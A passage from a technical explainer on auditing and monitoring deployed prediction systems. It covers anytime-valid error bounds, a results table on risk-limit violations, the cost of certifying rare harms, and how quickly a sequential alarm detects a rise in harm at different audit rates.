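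The operator has to choose cases at random, because investigating only complaints and alarms would leave silent errors out of the count. Lamaakal and colleagues sample from all recent cases and extend their method to selective risk. An operator who cares only about accepted cases can sample from those directly.

The bound also has to remain valid however often the operator checks it. An ordinary 95% bound can fail 5% of the time at each check, so someone who checks every day will probably see it fail eventually. Lamaakal and colleagues divide the total failure probability δ among the checks, with check t receiving

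δ_t = 6δ / (π²t²)

These shares never add up to more than δ, however many checks there are. A similar division within each check lets the operator decide when to stop auditing based on the results so far.

They tested the controller on three image streams with changing conditions, using a risk limit of 20%. The table counts the time steps at which the risk exceeded the limit.

| Method | Hospital scans | Pictures in changing styles | Artificial shifts |
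|---|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction alone | 14 | 27 | 19 |
| Full controller without the bound | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| Full controller with the bound | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The full controller could also adapt or retrain the model, so the last two rows give the fairest measure of the bound's contribution. On the hospital scans, using the bound raised the cost from 18.7 to 24.6 units. At the paper's price per label, 24.6 units would buy only 492 labels. Under the paper's formula, meeting a 20% limit takes at least 180 audited cases with no errors at the first check and about 430 at the ten-thousandth. The reported cost may therefore leave out some of the audits.

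The bound also applies to past predictions. Labels arrived 50 steps late in these tests, so the controller could not yet measure errors from the most recent 50 steps.

This bound is impractical for rare harms, because certifying a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require about 2.4 billion audited cases without harm. A binomial bound requires about 30,000 for a single check, but collecting them at 500 audits a day would take two months, and conditions might change again in that time. A controller with such a strict limit cannot quickly renew its proof of safety, but it can still raise an alarm when harm becomes clearly more common.

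### How long a rise in harm can go unnoticed

Suppose a controller takes 10,000 actions a day and is allowed to cause harm in at most 1 in 10,000. Conditions then change, and the harm rate rises tenfold to 1 in 1,000. The operator audits a random share of the actions and keeps a running product that starts at 1. Each audited harm multiplies the product by 10, because harm is ten times as likely at the higher rate, and each harmless action audited multiplies it by about 0.9991. The monitor raises an alarm when the product reaches 20.

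As with the gambler in a fair game described earlier, if the true rate never exceeds the limit, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the operator checks the product after every audit. One harm isn't enough to trigger the alarm. A second harm triggers it if it comes within about the first 1,790 audited cases, and a third triggers it if it comes within about the first 4,350.

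After the tenfold rise, the alarm sounds within about 1,680 audited cases half of the time and within about 6,100 audited cases 90% of the time. The delay in days depends on the audit rate.

| Share of actions audited | Audits per day | Median delay | Delay in the slowest 10% of cases | Expected harms during the median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 17 days | over 61 days | 170 |
| 5% | 500 | 3.4 days | over 12 days | 34 |
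| 20% | 2,000 | 20 hours | over 3 days | 8 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 4 hours | over 15 hours | 2 |

The number of harms in the last column is about 1.7 divided by the share audited, regardless of the amount of traffic. Obvious harms, such as collisions, belong in the last row because the operator learns about all of them without sampling, so audits matter most for harms that leave no obvious trace.

These delays assume that outcomes are known immediately and that the test begins when the rate rises. At 500 audits a day, a test that has already been running for a month would take about two weeks longer on average, because harmless cases have been shrinking the product. The operator can avoid most of that delay by starting a new test every week. To keep the total chance of a false alarm below 5% over 52 weekly tests, the operator has to raise the alarm level from 20 to 1,040, which adds about six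 days.

Counting near misses can reveal a rise in harms sooner than counting the harms themselves. If there are 20 near misses for every harm, and both become ten times as common, a monitor that counts near misses will raise the alarm about 20 times sooner than one that counts harms. The operator first has to check that near misses and harms rise together.

The operator can also respond to the monitor in stages, for example by raising the selection threshold when the product reaches 5 and stopping automatic action when it reaches 20, provided the fallback is still safer under the new conditions. If the rate of harm is at or below the limit, the chance of the product ever reaching 5 is at most 20%. A stricter threshold may not reduce the risk, as the language-model tests showed, so the operator should start a separate audit of the cases accepted under it and stop automatic action if harm remains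 too common.
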